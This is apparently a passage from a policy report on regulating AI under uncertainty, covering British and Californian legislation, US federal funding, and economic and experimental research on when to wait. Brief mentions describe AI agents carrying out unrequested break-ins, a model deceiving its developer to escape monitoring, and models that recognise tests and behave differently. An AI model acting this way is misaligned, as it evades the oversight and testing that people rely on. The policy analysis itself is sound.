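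A week after Narayan's speech, ministers tabled a narrower measure, an amendment on AI incidents to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the details would follow in secondary legislation, after consultation with industry. According to Miller's *Cyber security*, the government could gather information after someone lost control of an AI agent, but companies would not have to report near misses. When an MP asked for an example of an incident the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the clause much more broadly, as a power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world.

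On either reading, this is a rule for obtaining evidence, as Casper and colleagues had recommended. On Miller's reading, officials could demand information only after something had gone wrong. Britain's other main source of evidence, the institute's tests, was not secure either. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from examining leading models, though the institute had resumed its tests by October.

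On 30 November, Burnham told a committee of MPs that AI was at a "tipping point". The institute had warned him that AI's abilities might advance faster than people's ability to control them. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that the institute was also "highly uncertain" about the pace of progress. Burnham took this warning as a reason to hurry. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* announced that he would chair a new cabinet committee on AI and seek an international "Manchester Compact" on safety. He hoped to conclude it in November 2027, at a summit of the G20 group of large economies. The institute's evidence may not have persuaded him by itself. One commentator in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* credits his change of mind to the institute's letter and a cyberattack on the government's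 own welfare department.

Two days later, Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that the government would seek international agreement before it introduced a dedicated bill. Ministers gave this as their main reason for the order of events in late 2026. Uncertainty about future capabilities came up only indirectly, when the spokesperson said that existing law might one day fall short.

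The case for seeking international agreement first has some merit. Mondaq argues that an emergency "kill switch" for AI models, which the British government had rejected, would work only if countries agreed on when and how to use it. But a government doesn't need a treaty to require companies that sell AI in its market to register models or report incidents, and the European Union had not waited for one. The compact also depends on governments that may not want it, including that of the United States, a G20 member whose president, Donald Trump, had already dismissed the need for international guardrails.

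The compact has a target date, and the cabinet committee provides an office responsible for AI. Neither commits the government to introduce the bill by a specific month, or to proceed with it if the Manchester summit fails. By the definition used here, Britain had deferred its bill, even as its prime minister warned that time was short.

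## When waiting is rational, and how officials react to stated uncertainty

Britain's ministers had a diplomatic reason to hold back their bill. Economists give a more general reason to wait when officials will know more next year and can't undo what they do today. The same reasoning also shows when waiting does more harm than good, which depends heavily on whether better evidence will arrive in time.

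### The value of keeping options open

Suppose a government has to decide whether to build on wilderness without knowing how much people will value it later. It can still build next year if it waits, but it can't restore the wilderness after building. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that the chance to learn more adds value to leaving the land alone. The economist Claude Henry published a similar result the same year.

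The OECD, writing about cost-benefit analysis, defines the economic term *quasi-option value* as the value of the information a decision-maker gains by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only if the decision-maker is uncertain, can't reverse the action and can expect to learn more. Even an official who cares only about average results, not risk, should take it into account.

In AI policy, both acting and waiting can cause irreversible losses. If a developer publishes the weights of a dangerous model, no government can recall them, which is a reason to impose safeguards early. But companies can't recover what they spend complying with an unnecessary rule, and a small firm that closes because of it may never reopen, which is a reason to wait. Arrow and Fisher's argument therefore can't resolve the evidence dilemma by itself, because officials still have to compare how large and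 how likely the two kinds of loss are.

Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, argue that governments should make radical efforts to keep their options open in case AI transforms society. They assume without arguing that such AI is possible. Following their advice requires action, because a government with no testing staff and no power to demand information will have few options next year, however carefully it avoids commitments.

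Hanemann (1985) explains in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher's original argument also assumed information would arrive with time, whatever the government decided about the land. He calls this "independent learning". But companies hold much of the evidence about AI, so a government that waits without requiring them to disclose any of it may know little more a year later.

### A worked example

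As an illustration, suppose a safeguard costs 10 and prevents a harm of 100, and there is a 20% chance that the threat is real. If the government never acts, the expected harm is 20, so paying 10 looks sensible. But there is an 80% chance that it would waste the money, so it considers waiting a year for better measurements.

Let *h* be the chance that a real threat strikes during the wait, and *r* the chance that measurement reveals it in time if it hasn't struck. If measurement reveals the threat, the government buys the safeguard for 10. If not, it suffers the harm of 100. Then:

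cost of waiting = 0.2 × [100*h* + (1 − *h*)(10*r* + 100(1 − *r*))]

If *h* is 0.1 and *r* is 0.9, the loss from waiting is 5.4, and the government should wait. If *h* rises to 0.3 and *r* falls to 0.5, the loss grows to 13.7, and the government should act now.

| Chance that measurement reveals the threat | 10% chance of a strike during the wait | 30% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5.4 | 8.7 | 11.9 |
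| 70% | 8.7 | 11.2 | 13.7 |
| 50% | 11.9 | 13.7 | 15.5 |

The formula simplifies to 20 − 18*r*(1 − *h*), where *r*(1 − *h*) is the chance that a real threat does not strike during the year and officials then detect it. Waiting is better only if that chance is above about 56%. If a testing programme detects only half of real threats, waiting is not justified in this example, even if nothing could go wrong in the meantime. Poor data are therefore a reason to act here, unless someone is about to improve them, although officials sometimes cite poor data as a reason to wait.

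Better measurement is also worth less when the threat could strike soon. Suppose the government can raise *r* from 0.5 to 0.9. If the chance of a strike during the wait is 10%, the government can switch from acting now at a cost of 10 to waiting at a cost of 5.4, which saves 4.6. The saving falls to 1.3 at 30% and to zero at 50%, because acting now is still cheaper at that point. Advice to measure first therefore helps most when AI advances slowly. In Toner's scenario of ten years' progress in six months, *h* would be high, and even excellent tests might not justify a delay.

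This calculation needs a probability that the threat is real, which experts may disagree about, while comparing plans by their largest regret does not. If that probability is 15%, waiting is cheaper when the chance of catching a real threat in time is above 37%, and if it is 40%, that chance has to be above 83%. Below 10%, the safeguard costs more than the harm it can be expected to prevent, so the government has no reason to buy it yet.

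The formula leaves out false alarms. If measurement wrongly signalled a threat in a quarter of the cases where none existed, the cost of waiting would rise by 2. In the case with good measurement, waiting would then cost 7.4, and the government should still wait.

The calculation also assumes that none of the 10 can be recovered. Suppose instead that the government could buy the safeguard now, repeal it if a year of measurement showed no threat, and recover the full cost. Acting first would then cost 3.6, compared with 5.4 for waiting, even counting the cases in which the government repealed a safeguard it needed. The two options would cost the same if the government could recover about 7.8 of the 10. A sunset clause, which ends a law on a fixed date unless legislators renew it, makes repeal easier, but companies still don't get back what they have already spent.

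### When the technology improves in the meantime

The harm in the example stays at 100, but a more capable AI system may do more damage as well as more good. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) modelled an economy in which many sectors can adopt such a technology. It speeds up productivity growth but brings risks of misuse, which society learns about over time. In their model, it is best to adopt the technology gradually, typically slowly at first and then faster.

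Their most surprising result is that faster growth in a technology can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. This happens if the damage from misuse is large and proportional to the technology's productivity. Faster growth then makes mistakes more harmful, so it can be better to learn more before using the technology widely, even though waiting also means giving up more of its benefits.

The case for holding back on AI depends on how much the damage from a system grows with its ability and how much society learns during the slow early period. The damage from a system that helps design pathogens may well grow this way, while a program that drafts routine letters may never do much harm however good it gets. If companies keep their evidence private, society learns less and holding back achieves less.

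Slow adoption may also require early regulation. Firms that don't bear all the damage they cause choose inefficiently when to adopt a technology, so they may adopt it too fast if the government waits to regulate. Acemoglu and Lensman found that applying one rule to every sector helps but generally isn't enough. A government might therefore need stricter limits in hospitals than in advertising. Their model covers sectors adopting a technology, so it is a poor guide to the risks inside a single company that uses an unreleased AI model to build the next one.

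Governments can also produce evidence themselves. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) considered a regulator who disagrees with developers about the risks and can't observe what they really expect. They found that a tax on expected harm doesn't give the best result. They propose that the regulator first decide whether a developer may release a system at once or must test it in a *sandbox*, a controlled trial. After the trial, the regulator either approves the release or makes the developer withdraw the system. The trial supplies the information that Arrow and Fisher assumed would arrive on its own, but only if it is reliable. Models that recognise tests and behave differently during them would lower *r* in the worked example.

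A regulator may not know how quickly such trials will reveal anything. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) looks for the rule with the best worst-case result and finds that it is a fixed tax on risky research combined with a hard limit on experimentation. This approach puts uncertainty first because the regulator sets the rule without predicting how the evidence will develop. In practice, the regulator would have to choose a unit for measuring experimentation. Computing power is an obvious choice for AI, but a limit based on it would need regular revision, as a registration threshold does.

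### Officials who read numbers instead of words

All these models assume that officials respond sensibly to what they learn, but many people in intelligence work fear that a number can make a guess look scientific and prompt leaders to act rashly. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested this on 407 national security officials, most of them senior US military officers, and on 3,017 people recruited online.

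The participants read about proposed operations, such as a raid to free three American hostages in Syria. Some read that the hostages were "likely" to be in a certain compound, and others read that the chance was 65%. Both versions stressed that the analysts' judgments were subjective and based on incomplete information. Participants then rated their support for the operation and their support for waiting for more information, each on a seven-point scale.

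| Participants | Scenarios | Change in support for acting with numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 208 officials | Hostage raid, drone strike and military aid | −0.10, not statistically significant |
| The same group | Hostage raid with middling odds only | −0.92 |
| 199 other officials | Hostage raid with middling odds only | −0.81 |
| 1,458 online participants | Hostage raid, drone strike and military aid | −0.45 |

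If anything, numbers made officials more willing to wait. In the group of 199, average support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11, about half a standard deviation. But all the clear effects among officials come from one version of one scenario. Across all the scenarios, the larger group of officials barely changed its support for acting.

Caution also clearly meant holding back in these scenarios, because acting put soldiers and civilians at risk. An official who becomes more cautious about AI might want a new law quickly, or might want to wait before restricting a useful technology. People who defend numerical forecasts can cite this experiment against the fear that numbers cause a rush to act, but it gives no reason to expect that a forecast of a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 would get a bill passed.

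Friedman and colleagues also asked the 208 officials to estimate probabilities themselves, in answer to 35 questions such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. The officials who answered with percentages had Brier scores 14% worse than those who chose from seven phrases. Their percentages were too extreme, averaging 26 percentage points away from 50%, compared with 19 for the phrases. The gap in scores depends partly on how the phrases are converted into numbers, and fell to 6% under one alternative method. It also came mainly from the weakest participants, and was not statistically significant among officials with better than average scores.

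Training may correct much of this. Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, studied 1,894 national security officials and found that two minutes of training significantly improved how they judged uncertainty. An agency that has to estimate when AI will reach some capability could easily make time for such training, which would be a low-regret measure because officials estimate probabilities in every other field too.

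Neither of the 2017 experiments compared a confident forecast with an admission that nobody knows, the comparison that matters most for uncertainty-first advice. To test this directly, researchers could give some officials a single date for AGI, others a range of dates, and others the same range with a trigger for review. They could then ask each official what they would fund now and when they would reconsider.

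### Wide ranges and money for research

Much of the evidence officials see about AI comes as a wide range, such as METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had sped up by 1.5 to 2.8 times. *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) studied how people in development policy respond to such ranges. Its 400 participants came mainly from workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About 21% were policymakers, and the rest were researchers or staff who help run aid programmes.

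Participants first estimated how much two programmes, cash payments to families and school meals, would raise school enrolment. They then saw invented study results and estimated again. Vivalt and Coville compared the changes with those of a perfect statistician, who would follow this rule:

weight on new evidence = variance of old belief ÷ (variance of old belief + variance of new evidence)

Variance measures how spread out the plausible values are. Suppose an official expects enrolment to rise by 2 percentage points and a new study finds 6. If the two are equally uncertain, the study's weight is one half and the official's new estimate should be 4. If the study's range is twice as wide as the official's, its variance is four times as large, so its weight falls to one fifth and the new estimate should be 2.8.

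Participants adjusted too little for the width of the range, although this result was noisy and statistically significant in only one of the three main tests. They also changed their minds more after good news than after bad. To see how these errors add up, Vivalt and Coville simulated a typical participant who reads six studies. That person would think the programme about 9% more effective than the statistician would, and their 95% range would be 31% narrower. The policymakers started out more confident than the researchers, although they knew less about the programmes.

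The overconfidence could also affect how officials read estimates about AI. An official who reads "about twice as fast, between 1.5 and 2.8 times" may remember only "twice as fast". The preference for good news is harder to apply to AI, because a trade minister may welcome fast progress that worries a security adviser.

In another part of the study, 308 participants divided real money between the two programmes and further research, knowing that the organisers would carry out one randomly chosen person's decision. When the range for cash payments extended 5 points on either side of the estimate instead of 2, participants put 8.4 percentage points less of the money into those payments and 5.7 points more into research, the latter with a standard error of about 2.5.

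This is partly what uncertainty-first advisers hope for, since participants put more money into research. But they also took money away from a programme that might have worked. Nothing bad could happen to them during the research, so *h* was zero, and the experiment can't show whether officials would stop asking for more research once waiting became dangerous.

In a follow-up experiment with 877 online participants, people offered more for a study with a 99% interval than for one with the equivalent 95% interval, although both contained the same information. They responded more sensibly to sample sizes. Officials may therefore find METR's very wide range for GPT-5.6 Sol more informative if they also see the number of long tasks behind it.

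### Cooperation when nobody knows where the danger starts

International agreements such as the one Burnham hoped to reach in Manchester add another difficulty, because each government can leave the expensive work to the others. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, studied this problem with 500 students at a German university, divided into groups of ten. Each student could buy ten chips for a common pool at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip in the pool earned each member of the group €0.05. If the pool fell short of a threshold, every member lost €15.

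Some groups knew the threshold was 150 chips. Others knew only a range, and a computer picked the threshold after they had chosen. Students could make pledges before choosing, but they didn't have to keep them.

| Threshold | Groups, out of 10, that made sure of avoiding the loss | Students who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 | 46% |
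| 100 to 200 | 0 | 18% |

Barrett and Dannenberg had predicted a sharp break between the second and third rows. An expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 return. If the range is 10 chips wide and the group's total is already within it, one more chip cuts the chance of losing €15 by 10 percentage points, which is worth €1.50. If the range is 20 chips wide, the chip is worth only €0.75, so a selfish student stops buying. The chip's value equals its cost when the range is 15.8 chips wide.

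Better measurement may therefore do little for cooperation until it is very good. Narrowing the range from 100 chips to 30 would have been a great scientific advance, but it would not have made any group safe. A larger loss would also help, since by the same arithmetic a loss of €19 instead of €15 would make the last chip worth buying even when the range is 20 chips wide. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend enforcement where uncertainty is large, and give the example of the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer.

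*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012) found that cooperation survives uncertainty about how bad the damage will be, but not about where the threshold lies. If governments behave similarly, diplomats would gain more from knowing which AI capability is dangerous than from knowing precisely how much harm it would do. For biological weapons, that might mean finding the point at which a model lets a novice do work that used to require an expert.

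This reasoning applies to treaties and much less to domestic policy. Britain can secure its own power grid or require companies to report incidents without waiting for other countries to contribute. The students also knew that every number in their range was equally likely. *On the Provision of Public Goods* (2015) notes that earlier experiments on uncertain thresholds had used known probabilities like these. Governments don't have known probabilities for AI, and experts disagree about whether a threshold exists.

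Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested whether a warning partway through a game could still get players to cooperate. The 240 participants, in Australia, played in groups of six for ten rounds. Each player had $40 to spend on preventing a disaster that would take 90% of their remaining money. In some groups, the threshold, meaning the total the group had to spend to prevent the disaster, could be anywhere from $0 to $240. At the sixth round, some of these groups unexpectedly learned that it was between $84 and $156, and others that it was between $108 and $132.

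The narrower warning increased cooperation and reduced the chance of disaster, though not reliably, and the wider one did neither. A trigger for AI policy could fail in the same way if it fired halfway to the danger and gave governments only a rough idea of how close they were. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an earlier game, with a known final target, in which a compulsory midpoint target modestly improved a group's chances. Countries that sign an AI agreement could copy this by setting a date for a first step, such as sharing incident reports, well before they have to agree on stricter limits.

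All these groups knew when the game would end, while governments don't know when they will need to be ready for AGI. *Timing Uncertainty in Collective Risk Dilemmas Encourages Group Reciprocation and Polarization* (Fernández Domingos, Grujić and colleagues, 2020) studied groups that did not know when they would have to reach their target. Participants were generous early on, but outcomes were polarised. The early generosity is encouraging for people who tell governments to prepare without a date. But these participants knew they would have to meet a target eventually, while many officials still doubt that they will ever need to be ready for AGI.

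## California, from the SB 1047 veto to the SB 53 transparency law

In September 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, partly because he thought it lacked an evidence base. He then asked experts for a study, and exactly one year after the veto he signed a different law, SB 53. State senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills.

### What SB 1047 would have required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations at a cost above $100 million, as well as costly modifications of such models. Before training one, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and publish a safety protocol. The bill would also have barred the developer from releasing the model if it posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as a biological weapon that caused mass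 casualties or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage.

The ban also applied to any use of a model beyond training or evaluating it. It would probably have covered a company that had an unreleased model write code for its successor, so the bill reached the internal systems that worry people who study AI R&D automation.

SB 1047 would have required developers to hire independent auditors every year from January 2026 and report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could have reached 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, and 30% for later violations. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have overseen the rules, and a state agency would have revised the computing threshold every year from 2027.

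SB 1047's requirements did not depend on when AGI would arrive. A better argument from uncertainty than Newsom's was that developers could not have known in advance what a court would accept as "reasonable care." The bill would have required them to take such care against disasters that had never happened, using tests that experts did not yet trust.

### The veto message

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected to the bill's focus on the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also complained that it applied strict standards to large models even when they did very basic things, and ignored whether a system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. These objections imply that the bill covered too little in some ways and too much in others.

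Newsom then agreed with Wiener that California must not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He wrote that safety protocols "must be adopted" and that bad actors should face severe, enforceable consequences. But he would not accept a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities.

Newsom did not say which measurements such an analysis should include or what result would persuade him to sign a law. Data can show how AI has improved so far, but its future trajectory is a forecast, and forecasters disagree by decades.

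Newsom also wanted rules that kept pace with the technology, although SB 1047 already provided for its threshold to be revised yearly. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Zvi Mowshowitz found it hard to reconcile the governor's demand for safety protocols with his rejection of a bill that mainly required them. In a press release from the California State Senate, Wiener called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd". He also complained that Newsom's office had not raised its concerns while legislators could still change the bill.

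Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports that Newsom, in vetoing the bill, promised to work with leading researchers on the trajectory analysis and with the legislature in its next session. The best known of these researchers was Fei-Fei Li of Stanford. According to Fortune (2024), she had vocally opposed SB 1047 and ran an AI company that had raised $230 million, so Wiener's supporters had reason to expect a report that justified the veto.

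### What the experts reported

Li led the group with Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. They published a draft in March 2025, received more than 60 responses, and finished it in June. The draft's reviewers included Helen Toner, Yoshua Bengio and Arvind Narayanan. One of the two lead writers was Rishi Bommasani, who in 2024 had wanted a high standard of evidence for strong measures.

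Bommasani and colleagues reported that experts disagreed about whether AI would advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly, and that some evidence supported each view. They did not produce the trajectory Newsom had asked for, and they took no position on any particular bill.

They did describe what had changed since the veto. Models had become much better at multi-step reasoning, and OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test. Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. A Google model had passed the company's early warning threshold for cyberattacks. Most of this evidence came from the companies' own publications, so the state relied largely on voluntary disclosure to learn about the risks during its year of waiting.

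Bommasani and colleagues justified acting without a settled forecast by arguing that evidence includes more than harm that has already happened. Nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do enormous damage. They wanted officials to draw evidence about AI from simulations, tests that try to make models misbehave, and the history of other industries.

Bommasani and colleagues took the internet as their first historical case. Its designers built it for a small group of users who trusted one another, and researchers were already warning about weak computer security in the 1970s. In 1988 a graduate student's program, meant to count the machines online, disabled or infected between 5% and 10% of them within a day. By the time the internet became commercial, the weaknesses were very hard to remove. The group concluded that governments have limited time to build safety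 into a technology. But the early design choices also helped the internet grow, and nobody can show how much of that growth stricter rules would have prevented.

Bommasani and colleagues used tobacco and energy to show what happens when companies keep their research private. Tobacco companies' own studies confirmed that smoking was harmful, but the companies paid for public statements that stressed doubt. ExxonMobil's researchers predicted global warming fairly accurately, while the company called such projections speculative. Officials with access to this research could have acted sooner. The evidence about AI's worst risks is much weaker, so the comparison supports disclosure better than it supports strict limits. Bommasani and colleagues said they were not accusing AI companies of the same motives.

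The group also cited Britain's Stern Review, which estimated that cutting greenhouse gas emissions would cost about 1% of world output a year, while inaction could cost 5% to 20%. Nobody has comparable estimates for AI. Seat belts were a more encouraging example, since they saved lives without making cars less useful. The first modern belt appeared in 1959, but the United States didn't require belts in new cars until 1968. Bommasani and colleagues thought society had only a fraction of that time to settle the rules for AI.

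### What they recommended

Most of the group's recommendations would help the state get information. It wanted companies to disclose how they acquire training data, protect their models, manage risks and test models before release, and how people use the models afterward. In an earlier index, 14 major developers averaged 31% for openness about how they reduce risks and 15% for openness about their models' effects after release.

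They warned that disclosure alone would not be enough, because companies can mislead the public or fail to notice a danger. They therefore recommended independent assessments and legal protection for researchers who test models in good faith, since many companies' terms of service let them ban such researchers. They also suggested that whistleblower protection cover more than reports of illegal conduct, because ignoring a company's own safety policy can be dangerous without breaking any law.

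The group argued that incident reporting should start with a short, precise list of harms, which officials should extend as they learn. Developers would have to report, while users could do so voluntarily. A long list at the start could overwhelm officials with trivial reports. But a narrow list leaves out minor failures that officials could learn from before a serious one, and it may miss the unexpected risks that the group said reporting would reveal.

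Bommasani and colleagues compared four things a legal threshold could measure: the size of the developer, the cost of training, what the model can do, and how widely people use it. Officials can know the cost of training, including the computing power required, before it begins, but they can measure a model's abilities only after training and its effects only after release. Computing power is therefore a convenient first filter, but Bommasani and colleagues advised against using it alone. They also advised against general measures of company size, because a small company such as China's DeepSeek can build a very influential model. Whatever threshold officials chose, they would need a way to change both its value and what it measured.

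### What SB 53 kept and dropped

According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), Wiener introduced the new bill in January 2025, two months before the experts' draft. Legislators then amended it several times, and Newsom signed it on 29 September.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million | Over 10²⁶ calculations, with the fullest duties only for developers with yearly revenue above $500 million |
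| Dangerous models | No release or ordinary use at unreasonable risk of critical harm | Developer publishes and follows its own safety framework |
| Full shutdown | Developer must be able to do it | No such duty |
| Independent audits | Yearly from 2026 | None, but the developer discloses how far it used outside evaluators |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
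| Internal use | Covered by the ban on unsafe use | Confidential summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months |
| Largest fines | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million |
| Changes to the threshold | State agency, every year from 2027 | Legislature, after yearly recommendations from the state's technology department |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) makes some useful additions. Developers must publish a report on each new frontier model and may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Members of the public can report incidents, and a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can count as an incident even if nobody gets hurt. The bill also protects whistleblowers who report a substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk, even if their employer has broken no law, though SB 1047 had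 offered similar protection.

The largest loss was an outside standard, under which a court could have found a company's precautions inadequate, as SB 1047 would have allowed. SB 53 lets the state punish a company for breaking its own framework, but the company writes that framework and can change it if it publishes a justification within 30 days. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* notes that the new law also does not make developers liable for what others do with their models. The Reason Foundation's *Examining California's new tech-related laws*, which is wary of regulation, welcomed this narrower approach.

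The threshold is harder to reconcile with the veto. Newsom rejected a bill that focused on the largest models, then signed one that kept the same computing threshold and added a test of company size. Neither bill covers a dangerous model trained with slightly less computing power. The legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law. So either Newsom had changed his mind about the false sense of security, or that objection had not decided his veto.

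The experts' influence on SB 53 is easier to trace than that of most advice of this kind, because the legislature cited the group by name and copied some of its principles almost word for word. But legislators dropped its advice on outside assessment. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) shows that an earlier version required independent audits from 2030. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, legislators removed these audits, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and took away the attorney general's power to adjust who was covered, all to address opponents' concerns. These changes came from political bargaining, since the experts had found more evidence of risk and recommended more outside checking.

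### What the law reveals

SB 53's duties began in January 2026. The public can read the companies' frameworks and their reports on new models, with redactions for trade secrets and security. Large developers had already published many such documents voluntarily and can use them to comply. The law mainly makes the practice compulsory and gives the attorney general a way to punish false statements.

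The state receives the more sensitive information in private. By default, a company sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks of its internal models four times a year, but it may propose another reasonable schedule. Only staff with a specific need may read these summaries. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that incident reports are also exempt from public records requests, although the state may share them with legislators, the governor and the federal government. Outsiders therefore can't use the filings to judge whether the law is working, and a lack of public cases would not show that companies had nothing to report.

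The break-ins by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 show how narrowly SB 53 defines an incident. Three of its four categories require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing over $1 billion of damage. A break-in that caused no such harm would count only if the model had deceived its developer to escape its controls in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. SB 1047 would have covered a model that acted without a user's request, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. That definition would have fit the break-ins better, and OpenAI would have had three days to report them.

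The text of SB 53 also supports the complaint in CSET's workshop report that the law reveals little about AI R&D automation. A company must summarise any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from internal use, but it need not say how much of its research AI does or how fast its models are improving. Anthropic could have estimated that its progress had nearly doubled in speed without having to report that estimate to California, unless it formed part of such an assessment. The legislature could add two or three of CSET's indicators to the existing summaries without creating a new office or reporting schedule.

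### What the year of delay cost

Defenders of the veto can point out that no AI catastrophe occurred in the meantime and that California got a law that was easier to pass and obey. The state also gained regular reports on internal use, which may be more practical than asking a court to decide whether an unreleased model is unreasonably dangerous. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that Newsom presented the law as a blueprint for other states in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework. A modest law that other states copy could do more good than a strict one that none of them adopt, provided federal attempts to override state laws fail.

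Critics can answer that the study did not identify a reason to drop the stronger duties. California could have required disclosure and incident reports in 2024, then studied audits and liability while the first reports came in. Newsom could only sign or veto the whole bill, but his office could have proposed this two-step approach earlier. The clearest drawback is the delay to audits, which SB 1047 would have required from January 2026. SB 53 left them out, and auditing laws followed only in September 2026, two years after the veto.

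The expert group probably made a law more acceptable to people who had opposed SB 1047, so the defenders have the better case on the politics. But the concessions that followed had little to do with what the group had learned, which gives the critics the better case on the substance of the law.

On the five questions, California did better than Britain. The experts recommended actions the state could take at once, and SB 53 turned several of them into duties with deadlines. It assigned the Office of Emergency Services to collect reports. Funding is less secure, because a planned public computing cluster depends on a separate appropriation. The plan for the cluster is due in January 2027, a year later than under SB 1047. No level of AI capability triggers a review, but the technology department must recommend changes to the law's scope every year.

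Newsom postponed a decision and gave missing evidence as one of his reasons. This was not deferral in the sense used here, because he named people to study the problem and promised to return to it in the next session, though neither step required him to sign anything. He signed SB 53 without ever receiving the trajectory analysis he had asked for, which suggests that California could have adopted at least the disclosure rules a year earlier.

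## What federal officials in Washington did, 2025 to 2026

While California's legislators were replacing SB 1047, federal officials told several offices to measure AI or plan for it, but often didn't provide money and staff for the work. In the summer of 2026, AI company employees and a Washington think tank asked for much more, and the White House settled on a voluntary agreement with the companies.

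### The Action Plan and CAISI's budget

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended two kinds of measurement. CAISI would evaluate frontier models for national security risks, in partnership with their developers. The Department of Labor would set up an AI Workforce Research Hub to publish regular analyses of how AI affects jobs and to plan for a range of possible effects. The hub is a good example of uncertainty-first advice. But the plan generally named a department for each action without setting a deadline, and only Congress could provide the money.

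Congress was cautious about funding CAISI. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill* shows that lawmakers gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency, at least $55 million for AI research and measurement in fiscal 2026, but capped CAISI's share at $10 million. Granted AI's *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*, a company blog post, reports that the $10 million matched the level of the two previous years, so CAISI received no additional money for its new duties.

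For fiscal 2027, the administration asked for $16 million more for CAISI, which would bring its total to $27 million, and for 34 new AI posts. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026) reports this request alongside a proposed 54% cut to NIST as a whole, about two-thirds of which came from ending one-off projects that Congress had added. In April, members of the House had urged their colleagues to fund NIST's AI work fully, in *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). On 25 June, the House Science Committee advanced a bill to give CAISI a permanent basis in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Such a bill can authorise spending, but Congress must appropriate the money separately.

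The money had not arrived by November, when AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that CAISI's allocation was still $10 million a year. The centre also lacked a permanent leader. The administration had hired and fired one director within days in April, and his replacement had resigned after a few months. By August, Congress was asking why CAISI had suddenly stopped publishing its safety reports on AI systems. The administration's budget request had included $5 million for researching and publishing more evaluations of frontier models.

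In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cites an official who attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department, which CAISI is part of. Critics told AP that the White House might alter or suppress inconvenient findings. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. Either could happen, but outsiders won't be able to tell which if CAISI publishes nothing.

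### A Pentagon committee on AGI

Congress gave the Pentagon a task with firmer dates. Section 1535 of the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, created an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) sets this timetable:

- The defence secretary had to establish the committee by 1 April 2026.
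- It must meet at least once every three months.
- The deputy secretary must report its findings to Congress by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part.
- The committee's authority ends on 31 December 2027.

The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee, and the second-ranking officers of the armed services sit on it. Its members must analyse the direction of AI over several time horizons, including progress towards AGI, and how adversaries might use AI. They must also write a policy for systems more advanced than today's, estimate the money and people needed to carry it out, and set measurable goals.

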